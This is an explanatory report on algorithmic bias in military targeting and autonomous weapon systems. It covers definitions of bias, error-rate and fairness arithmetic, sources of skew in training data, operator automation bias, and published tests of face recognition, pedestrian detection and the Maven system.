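# Algorithmic bias in autonomous military systems and how well their operators understand them

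## The systems, the two meanings of bias, and what operators do

Armed forces use software to find and rank targets, and some of their weapons attack targets that no person has individually approved. Algorithmic bias in such a system means that its performance is systematically skewed, above all that its error rates differ between groups of people, places or objects. The system's operators are the people who use it, supervise it or approve its output, including the commander who authorises an attack. The harm a biased system does depends partly on whether its operators notice its errors.

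Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular arms. A conference in November 2026 left open whether any future rules will be legally binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Governments have paid less attention to bias. They increasingly voice concern about it but rarely discuss it in depth, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) report *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*.

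### Weapons that attack and software that recommends

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The UN's Group of Governmental Experts on these weapons (GGE on LAWS) has provisionally settled on much the same idea in its *Rolling text* (2025), which describes a combination of weapons and components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention.

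The Israeli Harpy, part drone and part missile, is a fielded example. It circles over an area, detects the emissions of an enemy radar and dives on the source. Its maker, the aerospace company IAI (2025), advertises it as "fully autonomous" and claims over 40 years of operational experience with it. A person decides whether to launch a Harpy and where to send it, but nobody approves the particular radar it hits.

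That description does not require artificial intelligence. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, note that some classifications even include landmines. Diplomats worry mostly about machine learning, in which software derives its rules from example data. Such software could let weapons operate in open, changing surroundings and attack individual people.

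A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions, which a person then accepts or rejects. The best-known American one is the Maven Smart System. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) report in *Beyond Targeting* that 20 people in an army corps used it in 2022 to do the targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in Iraq in 2003.

If an autonomous weapon misclassifies a civilian as a combatant, it attacks unless something stops it. The same error in a decision-support system causes harm only when a person believes the output and acts on it.

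A single system can fall on either side of the line, depending on its mode. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which a person engages the target that the system has selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages it alone. In a United Nations transcript of the expert group's talks, negotiators also distinguish between a group of targets that personnel have picked themselves, such as a particular formation, and a class of targets within which the system picks. A weapon that picks within a class stays inside the definition. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for a broader definition of the weapon, which should include the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets.

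As of March 2026, American policy required human judgement about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but the weapon could then operate autonomously without a person approving each engagement (Congressional Research Service, 2026). That June, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the underlying directive within 90 days.

### From collection to assessment

Military doctrines divide the targeting process differently. Blanchard and Bruun condense several of them into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets and the means to attack them, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. The phases overlap and repeat. An imaginary target, a house that may be serving as a temporary command post, helps show where software is used in the process.

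In the first stage, *collection*, drones photograph the house and other sensors record phone traffic around it. People decide where to point the sensors, and software merges the results with intelligence reports and perhaps social-media posts. During *identification*, software compares the building's shape, or the movements around it, with a profile of known command posts. When the target is a person, the software may look for daily routines similar to those of people already under suspicion.

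*Nomination* puts the house on a list of proposed targets. Software can generate and rank such lists, and militaries reportedly already use it this way. An analyst or officer decides whether the entry should go forward.

The *legal and collateral-damage checks* come next. Staff ask whether the house is a lawful target, how many civilians an attack might harm and which munition would harm the fewest. Software can map nearby infrastructure, estimate who is present and suggest a weapon; one American start-up has advertised a chatbot for choosing munitions. Humans still weigh civilian harm against military gain, and SIPRI describes wide agreement that an autonomous weapon cannot take over that task.

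A commander with the authority to order the attack gives *approval*. During the *strike*, software may track the target and send the order to a unit in the right format. An autonomous weapon itself finds and attacks a specific target that fits a general description people set beforehand, often along with limits on area and time. Finally, during *assessment*, software can help estimate the damage, and people decide whether to attack again.

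US admiral Brad Cooper wrote in March 2026 that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Even then, software can determine much of what those humans consider. A commander considers a particular house because earlier steps ranked it above others, and may never see the houses that ranked low or the evidence that a filter left out.

### Bias in the system and bias in its user

Algorithmic bias is a property of the system, present whether or not anyone looks at the output. It can come from society, from data and design, or from use in unfamiliar conditions. SIPRI gives the example of software whose training data linked groups of armed young men with the enemy. Such software may flag men who are hunting or firing into the air at a celebration.

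Automation bias is the user's tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. An officer who approves the strike on the celebration because the system flagged it, without looking at the video, shows automation bias. Either bias can occur without the other. For example, the same officer could over-trust a system whose errors fell evenly on everyone. When both occur, the system concentrates its mistakes on one group and the operator fails to catch them.

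People also make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which is the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is right or more reliable than the alternative. Militaries need operators whose reliance is calibrated, meaning they follow the machine's advice when it is likely to be right and reject it when it is likely to be wrong. Training operators and correcting skewed data address separate problems, so neither can replace the other.

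### Why the definition of algorithmic bias changes the policy

Experts disagree about what counts as algorithmic bias. Blanchard and Bruun (2024), in *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, trace much of the disagreement to motive. People who mainly want reliable systems use the word neutrally for any skew, while those who mainly want fair systems reserve it for skew that treats some groups unjustly. Blanchard and Bruun suggest a narrow definition for policymakers, skewed performance that leads to "unjustifiably different behaviours" depending on characteristics such as race, gender and class. *Algorithmic Bias and the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2018 primer from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, defines bias broadly as "deviation from a standard", where the standard may be statistical, moral or legal.

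UNIDIR raises the possibility that a weapon's sensors perform badly because the soil in the war zone differs from the soil in the training data. Under the narrow definition, this is an ordinary reliability fault unless the soil type coincides with where some social group lives. Under the broad definition it is bias, so bias testing has to look for it. A government that adopts the narrow definition will therefore focus on representative data about people, separate error rates for women and men or for different ethnic groups, and rules against discrimination. One that adopts the broad definition will also test across terrain, weather and building styles, and may bar a system from places where it performs badly.

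The broad definition of bias includes skews that a military wants, such as a weapon's inclination towards one type of enemy tank, so the policy cannot be to remove all bias. UNIDIR remarks that arguably only a random number generator would have none. Somebody has to choose which deviations to correct, and correcting one sometimes creates another. For example, an algorithm that ignores legally protected information may become less statistically accurate.

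The narrow definition also requires someone to judge which differences are unjustified. It excludes errors that fall evenly on all civilians, however many people they kill. There is a good case for including places and objects, as the wording at the start of this section does, because a misidentified building usually has people in it.

### Counting errors

Testing for bias under either definition requires error rates, which are easy to confuse. In an invented example, a system examines 10,000 people in a district, 100 of whom are lawful targets.

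| | Flagged as target | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lawful target | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not a lawful target | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of real targets in the population the system examines, here 100 in 10,000, or 1 per cent. The false-positive rate is how often the system flags people who are not lawful targets, here 495 of 9,900, or 5 per cent. The false-negative rate is the share of real targets the system fails to flag, here 10 of 100, or 10 per cent. Precision is the share of flagged people who are real targets, here 90 of 585, or about 15 per cent. The same measures apply to objects.

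So the system classifies about 95 per cent of people correctly, and about 85 per cent of the people it flags are not lawful targets. The low base rate is responsible. Writing *b* for the base rate, *p* for the false-positive rate and *n* for the false-negative rate:

precision = *b*(1 − *n*) / [*b*(1 − *n*) + (1 − *b*)*p*]

If 1,000 of the 10,000 people were targets and the two error rates stayed the same, the system would flag 900 targets and 450 other people, and precision would rise to 67 per cent. An officer who takes "95 per cent accurate" to mean that a flagged person is 95 per cent likely to be a target has made a serious but understandable mistake.

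Totals can also hide a skew that shows only when errors are counted separately for each community. Suppose 9,000 of the people who are not targets belong to one community and 900 to another. A false-positive rate of 4 per cent in the first gives 360 wrong flags, and a rate of 15 per cent in the second gives 135, for the same total of 495.

The consequences of a false negative depend on what the software is meant to detect. When a target detector misses a fighter, the military loses an opportunity to attack. Software meant to detect civilians near a target can also miss people, such as those in wheelchairs if the training images contained none. The strike then looks safer than it is.

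### What operators can foresee and understand

Predictability is how well a person can foresee what a system will do in given conditions, and understandability is how well they can grasp why it does it. An operator can have one without much of the other. Someone who has watched a classifier label thousands of vehicles correctly in the desert can predict its next label there without knowing which features produce it. In a city, the prediction may fail because of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a system was trained in and those it is used in.

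UNIDIR describes a weapon that fires on ships that cross a boundary, while its commander mistakenly believes that it distinguishes friends from adversaries. The weapon works as its makers intended, but it will fire on friendly ships that cross the boundary and not on hostile ones that wait just outside it. To the commander, this looks like bias.

The US directive on autonomy addressed both qualities. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, it required weapons to function as anticipated in realistic conditions and their interfaces to be "readily understandable to trained operators". One attempt to meet the second requirement is explainable AI, a family of methods that give users reasons or supporting information for a model's output.

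### Three legal rules

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, determines who and what is a lawful target. Under its rule of distinction, parties to a conflict must tell combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and attack only lawful targets. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule of precautions in attack requires parties to take constant care to spare civilians. They must do everything feasible to verify targets and minimise civilian harm, and must call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

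States party to Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, must also carry out a weapons review, which is a legal check of each new weapon before use.

### What the evidence can establish

Militaries keep most of these systems and their test results secret, so no body of public evidence traces a fielded system from its training data to the people it hits. Theory can show how skewed data leads to skewed targeting, but not how large the effect is in a real weapon. UNIDIR's weapon examples are hypothetical, and SIPRI worked from a literature review, five interviews and a workshop of 15 experts on invented cases. Tests of public models measure actual error rates, but the models and images may differ from those an army uses. Experiments can isolate what makes people accept bad advice, but the volunteers are not under fire. Accident investigations may examine the real machine and its crew, but they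 cover only the few events serious enough to prompt an inquiry, so they cannot supply a general error rate. War reporting is often the only public information about current use, and outsiders can seldom check its sources. Legal analysis can establish what operators owe to the people they might strike, but not how operators actually behave. Even Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who have studied Maven directly, acknowledge that security classification limits their analysis of the systems now in use.

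## Theory of how bias in data and design changes who is targeted

Software that picks out targets learns from examples that people collected and labelled. Developers decide what it should optimise, and an armed force decides where to use it. Bias can enter at each of these steps, often unintentionally.

### How researchers classify the sources of bias

Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, distinguished five sources of algorithmic bias. Training-data bias arises when the examples differ from the conditions of intended use. Focus bias arises when the software uses information it should not, such as a legally protected characteristic. Processing bias comes from how the algorithm itself transforms data. Transfer-context bias arises when people use a system outside its intended setting, and interpretation bias arises when a person or another machine misreads the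 output. UNIDIR's 2018 primer uses the same five sources and adds weapons examples. It credits Danks with input, so it is not independent support for the list.

SIPRI instead groups the sources of bias by whether they originate in society, development or use. Blanchard and Bruun suggest that society is the ultimate source, because past inequality shapes every later stage, including the choice of which systems to build and whom to use them against.

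The two schemes classify some cases differently. Suppose developers train a threat detector on rural images, knowing that the army will also use it in cities. Danks and London would call this training-data bias, because cities were always an intended setting. Blanchard and Bruun would class it as bias in use, which for them includes intended uses that developers failed to account for. The classification may affect whether people blame the developer for the training data or the deploying unit for how it used the system.

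Danks and London also count a user's misreading as a source of algorithmic bias, although UNIDIR concedes that "user failure" may be more accurate. SIPRI treats over-trust as magnifying an existing bias. SIPRI's definition of bias covers only unintended and unfair skew, so it excludes biases that designers add on purpose.

### Skewed samples and inherited labels

The NSA, the American signals-intelligence agency, once tried to find terrorist couriers in Pakistani phone records. Its leaked slides, *Skynet courier detection via machine learning*, describe a program that learned from seven known couriers and 100,000 randomly chosen phone users. The program compared people on 80 variables, according to Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* The analysts tested it by training it on six of the couriers and checking whether it could find the seventh.

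With so few examples, accidental similarities look like signs of guilt. If most of the seven happened to travel the same road, other people on that road would score higher, and a courier who worked differently would score low. Seven cases also measure the miss rate only roughly, because each courier found or missed changes it by 14 percentage points.

Samples can also omit some people and things altogether. SIPRI gives the example of a weapon trained only on images of male combatants, which therefore fails to recognise female combatants. Blanchard and Bruun describe software that uses Western churches as its model of protected buildings and so leaves places of worship in other styles unprotected. Cameras rarely capture people surrendering, so data sets contain few examples of it. Chandler (2021) reports in *Does Military AI Have Gender?* that the technology chief of the Pentagon's AI centre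 acknowledged in 2020 that the data behind its systems at the time did not represent the world's terrain or faces.

A label may be wrong even when the sample is good. The NSA assumed that its 100,000 random phone users were not targets. That was probably true of nearly all of them, but nobody had checked. Labels for the people a military does suspect come from earlier analysts, so they cover only the people those analysts found. UNIDIR points to the same fault in American software that scores offenders' risk of committing another crime. The software was trained on arrests, and police arrest more people in the communities they watch most closely.

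Blanchard and Bruun give a military example of this problem, in which a data set correctly lists every terrorist cell that forces have targeted in a region. If intelligence agencies watched some places more than others, they found more cells there. A model trained on the list will then rank a heavily watched valley above a less watched one, even if both contain the same number of fighters.

### Proxies for combatant status

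Chandler describes an exercise in which military cadets programmed small robotic tanks, armed with spears, to burst red balloons and spare the other colours. Real fighters often wear no distinguishing colour, so software relies on proxies, which are measurable features that tend to accompany what it cannot measure directly.

Prepaid phones are one possible proxy for membership of an armed group, but in some communities many civilians use them too. Phone activity can also be a proxy for the presence of civilians, but SIPRI warns that software using it may overlook people with little phone access. A weapon that recognises surrender only by arms raised above the head may attack someone who surrenders with another gesture. Software designed to detect threatening behaviour may wrongly classify a person with a disability as a threat because they shout or do not respond.

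Social contacts are a similarly unreliable indicator, because a program that scores people by their calls to known fighters will also pick out a fighter's brother, landlord and doctor. In a town run by an armed group, almost everyone may have contact with a fighter. Age and sex are even cruder indicators, because treating men of fighting age as likely combatants puts every civilian man of that age at greater risk.

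Removing a sensitive characteristic from the data does not remove its influence if other variables carry the same information. UNIDIR gives the example of a bank that ignores race but uses addresses, which often correlate with race. A military that deleted ethnicity from its data but kept home district and dialect would have the same problem. Danks and London describe a harder case, in which gender correlates with a trait that is legitimate to use but that nobody can measure directly. They leave open whether an algorithm may then use gender as a stand-in.

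### Objectives and alert thresholds

Developers also choose a loss function, a formula that sets how bad each kind of mistake is. The data don't determine these weights. Suppose developers decide that missing a fighter is ten times as bad as flagging a civilian. Software that minimises the expected loss will then flag anyone whose estimated probability of being a fighter is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent.

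Even a threshold with a low error rate can wrongly flag thousands of people when a program screens millions. In the NSA slides, the program wrongly flagged 0.18 per cent of people when its threshold was set to miss half the couriers. The agency had phone records for about 55 million people, so that rate could mean about 99,000 wrong flags, according to Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016). The NSA also claimed a rate of 0.008 per cent in certain tests, which would still mean 4,400 people. A flag is not a strike, but someone would have to sort the couriers from the thousands of people wrongly flagged.

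A single threshold can affect two groups differently even when the scores are calibrated. *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) describes two rooms of 20 people, each with ten innocent people, and a conviction threshold of 0.5. In one room the evidence is strong, so half the people score 0.9 and half score 0.1, and one innocent person is convicted. In the other room four innocent people are convicted, as would happen if the scores were 0.6 and 0.4. The military parallel is a well-observed district beside one that analysts know only through phone records. Civilians in the poorly observed district are falsely flagged more often because the army knows less about them.

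### Changed conditions and misread outputs

War changes the population that the software was trained on. SIPRI cites evidence that the share of people with disabilities can rise from around 16 per cent in peacetime to as much as 30 per cent during conflict. Civilians also travel differently in wartime, so software trained on prewar movement may treat families fleeing at night by back roads as suspicious. This problem, called distribution shift, can occur even when the system is used in the place it was designed for.

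A system may also behave in a biased way when commanders use it somewhere new. UNIDIR suggests that a weapon that works well on open terrain could show bias in a crowded city. It notes that forces have often used weapons in settings, or against targets, that the designers did not intend.

Misreading a system's output can also skew who is targeted. UNIDIR describes a hypothetical surveillance program that estimates the uncertainty in its identification of a person, and a second system that treats this estimate as the probability that the person is a terrorist. People with few official records, such as refugees, would then be ranked as the most likely terrorists.

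### Bias that designers want

Some statistical bias improves a system. A flexible model that learned from seven couriers would fit the quirks of those seven. To limit this, developers can use regularisation, which pulls the model towards a simpler pattern. The model's estimates are then systematically a little off, but they depend much less on which couriers were in the sample, so the model may make fewer mistakes about new people. Statisticians call this the bias-variance trade-off.

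Other deliberate biases serve moral or legal ends. Danks and London describe a weapon with an "ethical regulator" that prevents it from firing at perceived combatants near a UNESCO-protected site. The regulator biases the weapon against firing there, compared with a neutral targeting algorithm.

Developers can also use one bias to offset another, for example by giving extra weight to images of people whom the training set under-represents. They need to know the size of the original skew to correct it accurately, and UNIDIR says they rarely do. If they have too few samples, they may also have to assume a base rate. If they assume that 10 per cent of a population are combatants when the true figure is 2 per cent, the system will probably flag too many people as combatants.

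### A worked example

Suppose a system examines 100,000 adults in two groups. In each group, 2 per cent are combatants and the rest are civilians. The system correctly identifies 90 per cent of the combatants in both groups, but its false-positive rate is 1 per cent in group A and 3 per cent in group B. Any of the routes above could have caused the difference.

| | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
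| Adults | 80,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Combatants | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Combatants flagged | 1,440 | 360 | 1,800 |
| Civilians flagged | 784 | 588 | 1,372 |
| All people flagged | 2,224 | 948 | 3,172 |
| Precision | 65% | 38% | 57% |

The system classifies 98.4 per cent of people correctly, yet 43 per cent of the people it flags are civilians. Group B makes up a fifth of the population but 43 per cent of those wrongly flagged. About two in three flags on people in group A are correct, compared with fewer than half in group B.

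### When strikes supply the next labels

If the army struck everyone the system flagged and recorded each as a combatant, its files would show combatants making up 2.8 per cent of group A and 4.7 per cent of group B, when the true figure is 2 per cent in both. A new model trained on those files would treat people in group B as about 1.7 times as likely to be combatants as people in group A. If the army checked the old system against the same files, it would find a precision of 100 per cent.

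This is an extreme case. Armies do not strike everyone on a list, and an honest investigation after a strike can correct a wrong label. The loop depends on how many wrong labels remain uncorrected.

UNIDIR describes a related loop in lending. A bank that refuses loans to a group never learns whether its members would have repaid them, so the refusals continue. A military that never looks for fighters in a district likewise gathers no evidence that they are there. Blanchard and Bruun note that some systems adapt to individual users' preferences, so users can create a loop even without a strike. An analyst who readily approves flags from one district may lead the software to send more of them.

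### Why measures of fairness conflict

Some inequality is unavoidable when groups have different base rates, but these two groups have the same base rate, so Group B's extra false positives are not mathematically inevitable.

This became clear in a dispute over COMPAS, a program that scores American defendants on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk score. The program's maker replied that a high-risk score was about equally reliable for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both findings could be true when the groups reoffend at different rates. In the data, from a Florida county, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended.

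Chouldechova's proof needs only the definitions of the error rates. Let *p* now stand for the base rate, as it does in that paper, and suppose that a system examines *N* people:

- It correctly flags *N* × *p* × (1 − false-negative rate) targets.
- It wrongly flags *N* × (1 − *p*) × false-positive rate other people.
- There are (1 − precision) / precision wrong flags for every right one.

Dividing the wrong flags by the right ones therefore gives:

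[(1 − *p*) × false-positive rate] / [*p* × (1 − false-negative rate)] = (1 − precision) / precision

Rearranging gives the identity:

false-positive rate = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × (1 − false-negative rate)

If two groups have the same precision and false-negative rate, only the base rate *p* can differ on the right-hand side of the equation, so when it does, their false-positive rates must differ too. With a precision of 65 per cent and a false-negative rate of 10 per cent, the false-positive rate is about 1.0 per cent at a base rate of 2 per cent and about 4.2 per cent at a base rate of 8 per cent. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) gives the two exceptions, which are equal base rates and a system that produces no false positives.

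### Which kind of fairness a military must give up

Chouldechova sets out three ways to tune a classifier, each of which lets one measure differ between groups. Applied to the groups with base rates of 2 and 8 per cent, they give these results:

| Measure allowed to differ | False-positive rate (2% group / 8% group) | False-negative rate | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| False-positive rate | 1.0% / 4.2% | 10% / 10% | 65% / 65% |
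| False-negative rate | 1.0% / 1.0% | 10% / 79% | 65% / 65% |
| Precision | 1.0% / 1.0% | 10% / 10% | 65% / 89% |

Few commanders would accept missing 79 per cent of the combatants in one group, so the practical choice is between unequal false-positive rates and unequal precision. Equal precision is convenient for the officer, because a flag is then equally likely to be correct in every group, but equal false-positive rates matter more to civilians, because civilians in every group then run the same risk of being wrongly flagged. SIPRI notes that no rule of international humanitarian law mentions bias, so the law does not specify which statistic to equalise.

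If the aim is to spread the risk to civilians evenly across groups, the military should give up equal precision. Officers would then have to know that a flag is less reliable in the group with fewer combatants, and check flags in that group more carefully. The system may also need a different threshold for each group, which means two people with identical scores could be treated differently.

*Fairness in machine learning* (2020) rejects that aim. It argues that unequal false-positive rates are not unfair in themselves, and that the word "bias" should be reserved for inaccurate scores or inappropriate thresholds, because otherwise virtually every predictive process would count as biased and the word would be uninformative. This argument has merit, since the identity shows that false-positive rates can differ without any fault in the scores.

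But this argument can be used to excuse too much. *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact* (2023) warns about tests that accept any gap in error rates as long as differences in base rates explain it. For example, software might know only which group a person belongs to, when 51 per cent of one group and 49 per cent of the other are targets. With a threshold of 50 per cent, it would flag every innocent member of the first group and nobody in the second, and such a test could still pass it.

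The argument also depends on reliable base rates. Chouldechova points out that the COMPAS data record new arrests, but many offenders are never caught. In the FBI figures the paper cites, American police solved 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes. Armies may know even less about how many combatants live in each community, and what they do know may come from the same skewed surveillance as the training data. A military that cites a group's higher base rate to justify more false positives in that group should have independent evidence for that rate.

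Equal false-positive rates can also be misleading. *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* describes a jury that convicts Black defendants more readily, but whose false-positive rate for them is no higher because prosecutors are also biased. The rate depends on who enters the system. In the worked example, adding 39,200 harmless people whom the system did not flag to group B would lower the group's false-positive rate from 3 to 1 per cent without removing any of the 588 civilians from the list.

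### Whether unbiased data would solve the problem

If better data brought group B's false-positive rate down to 1 per cent, the system would wrongly flag 980 people altogether instead of 1,372. But 35 per cent of the people it flagged would still be civilians.

Removing bias from the data does not solve the problem, for several reasons. Designers choose the loss function and thresholds, and unbiased data do not determine those choices. Data that were representative at the start of a war can become unrepresentative as it goes on. An accurate record may still describe an unequal world, as the list of targeted terrorist cells does. Where base rates differ, the identity applies to every system that makes false positives, whatever data it learned from.

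Some of SIPRI's experts warned that collecting representative data also requires surveillance. A military may have to watch people more closely to gather examples of local dialects, family structures and religious minorities. Many military systems are also built on general-purpose models from private companies, whose developers may not know where an army will use the models.

### Whether gender and race are the main danger

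Chandler argues that gender and race belong at the centre of the debate. Identifying combatants, the system's basic task, will probably involve criteria such as gender, age, race and ability. Assumptions about men's roles may lead the system to classify civilian men as fighters. A sample that matches the population exactly does not prevent this, because the population itself has gender inequalities. If software flags only men, and men are half of all civilians, the false-positive rate for civilian men is twice the rate for all civilians.

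The Global Observatory's *AI is Often Biased*, also by Chandler, adds that a system might not recognise a woman of colour near a military fortification as human, while men become "hyper-visible as targets". Unlike random mistakes, such systematic errors keep affecting the same community until somebody finds and corrects them.

Those who see bias as one case of unreliability can reply that much of this evidence comes from civilian software. Chandler cites a review of 133 biased AI systems, 44 per cent of which showed gender bias. Because the review covered only biased systems, it does not show how common bias is. Chandler acknowledges that military uses have been studied less, and some states cited the need for more research as a reason not to mention gender and racial bias in a UN draft. That is a weak reason, because the same lack of research means that nobody has shown these systems to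 be fair.

Many dangerous errors have little to do with the identity of the people at risk. A sensor that fails on unfamiliar soil can endanger anyone nearby. Demographic bias matters little for a weapon that targets radars, unless the bias also affects the estimate of who is close to them. But when software nominates people as targets, sex and age are hard to keep out of the target profile, so it is essential to measure error rates separately for different groups.

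Even there, ordinary error can do more harm than skew. In the worked example, equal treatment of the two groups would prevent 392 wrong flags and leave 980. Skew would cause more wrong flags than ordinary error only if group B's false-positive rate rose above 6 per cent, six times group A's rate. Tests of commercial face-analysis programs have found even wider gaps between darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men, though those programs classified people by sex, not by whether they were combatants.

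## Tests of recognition and language models for unequal error

Most measurements of unequal error come from civilian software, which researchers can obtain and run themselves. Some of the gaps they have found are far wider than the threefold one in the worked example above, while others appear in one program but not in another.

### How a test works

A tester first chooses the groups to compare, and the available records limit the choice. NIST, the US standards institute, runs large public tests of face recognition but lacks detailed data on ethnicity. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes using country of birth instead, for countries with little recent migration from other continents.

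Somebody also has to label the examples. For *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) had two people independently label pedestrians in street images as male or female and as adult or child. An arbitrator helped settle disagreements.

Recognition software gives each image, or pair of images, a score and reports a detection or match when the score reaches a threshold. The tester fixes this threshold before comparing groups. NIST applies one threshold to everybody because a system in use usually cannot adjust its threshold to the person in the picture. The tester then calculates each group's false-positive and false-negative rates. Each rate needs a confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true rate given the sample size.

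Finally, the tester repeats the exercise under field conditions, such as night, rain or a different camera. Each condition needs enough examples of every group. Li and colleagues could not test fog or snow because hardly any of their images showed either.

### Why small groups need large tests

The width of a confidence interval depends heavily on how many people from the group are in the test. For a measured error rate *p* among *n* people, the 95 per cent interval extends roughly this far on either side:

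1.96 × √[*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*]

Suppose a tester picks 10,000 civilians at random, and 100 of them belong to a minority. The software wrongly flags 1 per cent of the majority and 3 per cent of the minority. The margin of error is 0.2 percentage points for the 9,900 people in the majority but 3.3 points for the 100 in the minority, whose true rate could be close to zero or above 6 per cent. The test therefore cannot show that the software wrongly flags the minority more often, even though the measured rate is three times as high.

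A tester needs about 1,120 members of the minority to reduce the margin of error for that group to 1 percentage point. A random sample would need about 112,000 people to include that many. Testers can seek out members of the minority instead, but an army may have few images of them. The images also need to show different people, because a thousand video frames of the same ten men contain little more information than ten photographs.

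### Face recognition

*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, made the problem widely known. It tested the commercial face-analysis programs mentioned earlier and found error rates of up to 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women and no more than 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men. Those programs only classified people by sex, whereas a soldier checking faces against a watch list needs software that identifies individuals.

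NIST tests face recognition software that companies submit, using images it does not release. To count false matches, it compares more than a billion pairs of good-quality portraits of different people. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, the two people in each pair are of the same sex, age group and region of birth, and the threshold allows three false matches per 100,000 comparisons overall.

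The best-performing face recognition program in March 2025 falsely matched West African women over 65 in about one in 50 comparisons and Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 in about one in 15,000, a 358-fold difference before rounding, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. Across the ten best programs, the average false-match rate was 23 times as high for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, 4.6 times as high for women as for men, and 2.9 times as high for people over 65 as for those aged 20 to 35. Rates of missed matches differed much less between groups.

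The 358-fold gap is the least reliable of these numbers because it is the ratio of two noisy error rates, each from a small group. Cameras, lighting and the number of mislabelled photographs may also differ between countries. The chief scientist of one face-recognition company said the gap between racial groups is about 1.5-fold in practice. But the company has an interest in a low figure, and a 23-fold average across ten programs is hard to attribute to noise.

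As with the NSA's phone records, a tiny error rate adds up when software searches a long list. NIST gives an invented example of a list with 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The software confuses two women once in 100,000 comparisons and two men once in 10 million. A woman who is not on the list has nearly a one-in-five chance of a false match, because the software compares her with 20,000 women. A man's chance is 0.8 per cent. Errors add up in the same way when an army checks passers-by against a watch list.

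The gap in error rates between groups varies greatly from program to program. In NIST's tests of facial recognition searches, one program's estimated false-match rate was about four times as high for West African women as for European women, while another's was about 60 times as high.

### Pedestrian detection

Software that spots people in street scenes is closer to what a drone needs, because it only has to notice that somebody is there. Brandão (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, tested 24 leading detectors and found that every one missed children more often than adults. Li and colleagues later tested eight detectors on 8,311 images from driving data sets. They counted only pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall and had little or nothing in front of them. On average, the detectors missed these shares of each group:

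| Group | Missed by day | Missed at night |
|---|---:|---:|
| Men | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Women | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Adults | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Lighter-skinned people | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Darker-skinned people | 27.2% | 44.0% |

The images contained 19,524 labelled adults but only 591 children, about 70 of whom appeared at night. Each detector's night-time figure for children therefore has a margin of error of roughly 10 points. The average night-time gap between children and adults was 25 points, much larger than that margin.

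More accurate detectors did not have more equal miss rates for adults and children. Faster R-CNN, one of the two best, missed 5 per cent of adults and 26 per cent of children, a fivefold difference. PRNet, the worst, missed 45 per cent of adults and 61 per cent of children. An army that picked the detector with the best overall score would miss fewer children, but children would make up a larger share of the people it missed.

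Children take up less of an image than adults, which probably explains part of the gap. A tester can check this by comparing people of the same height in pixels. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) uses this kind of control to test whether detectors miss people more often in certain poses.

The evidence on skin tone is conflicting. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) found that detectors did worse on darker-skinned pedestrians, and that neither time of day nor obstructions explained the difference. Li and colleagues used skin-tone labels for the same collection of driving images and found no significant gap on average, though three of their eight detectors missed lighter-skinned people significantly more often. A skin-tone result for one detector therefore doesn't reliably predict the result for another.

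These tests compared people by age, sex and skin tone, but not by clothing or disability. Suitable images of disabled people are particularly hard to find. *No Pedestrian Left Behind* (2026), a study of traffic lights that adapt to vulnerable pedestrians, relied on simulation and called for real video of crossings, labelled by type of road user.

### Objects seen from the air

The best-known military accuracy figures are for Maven's recognition of objects in drone and satellite images. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility, as Livingstone (2026) recounts in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*. Maven's training images came disproportionately from deserts,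 and it was less accurate in other terrain.

Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives an earlier, higher figure. A week into Maven's first combat trials, the software identified people, vehicles and types of building in drone video about 80 per cent of the time. The two tests may have used different objects, images and scoring, so the difference does not show that Maven got worse.

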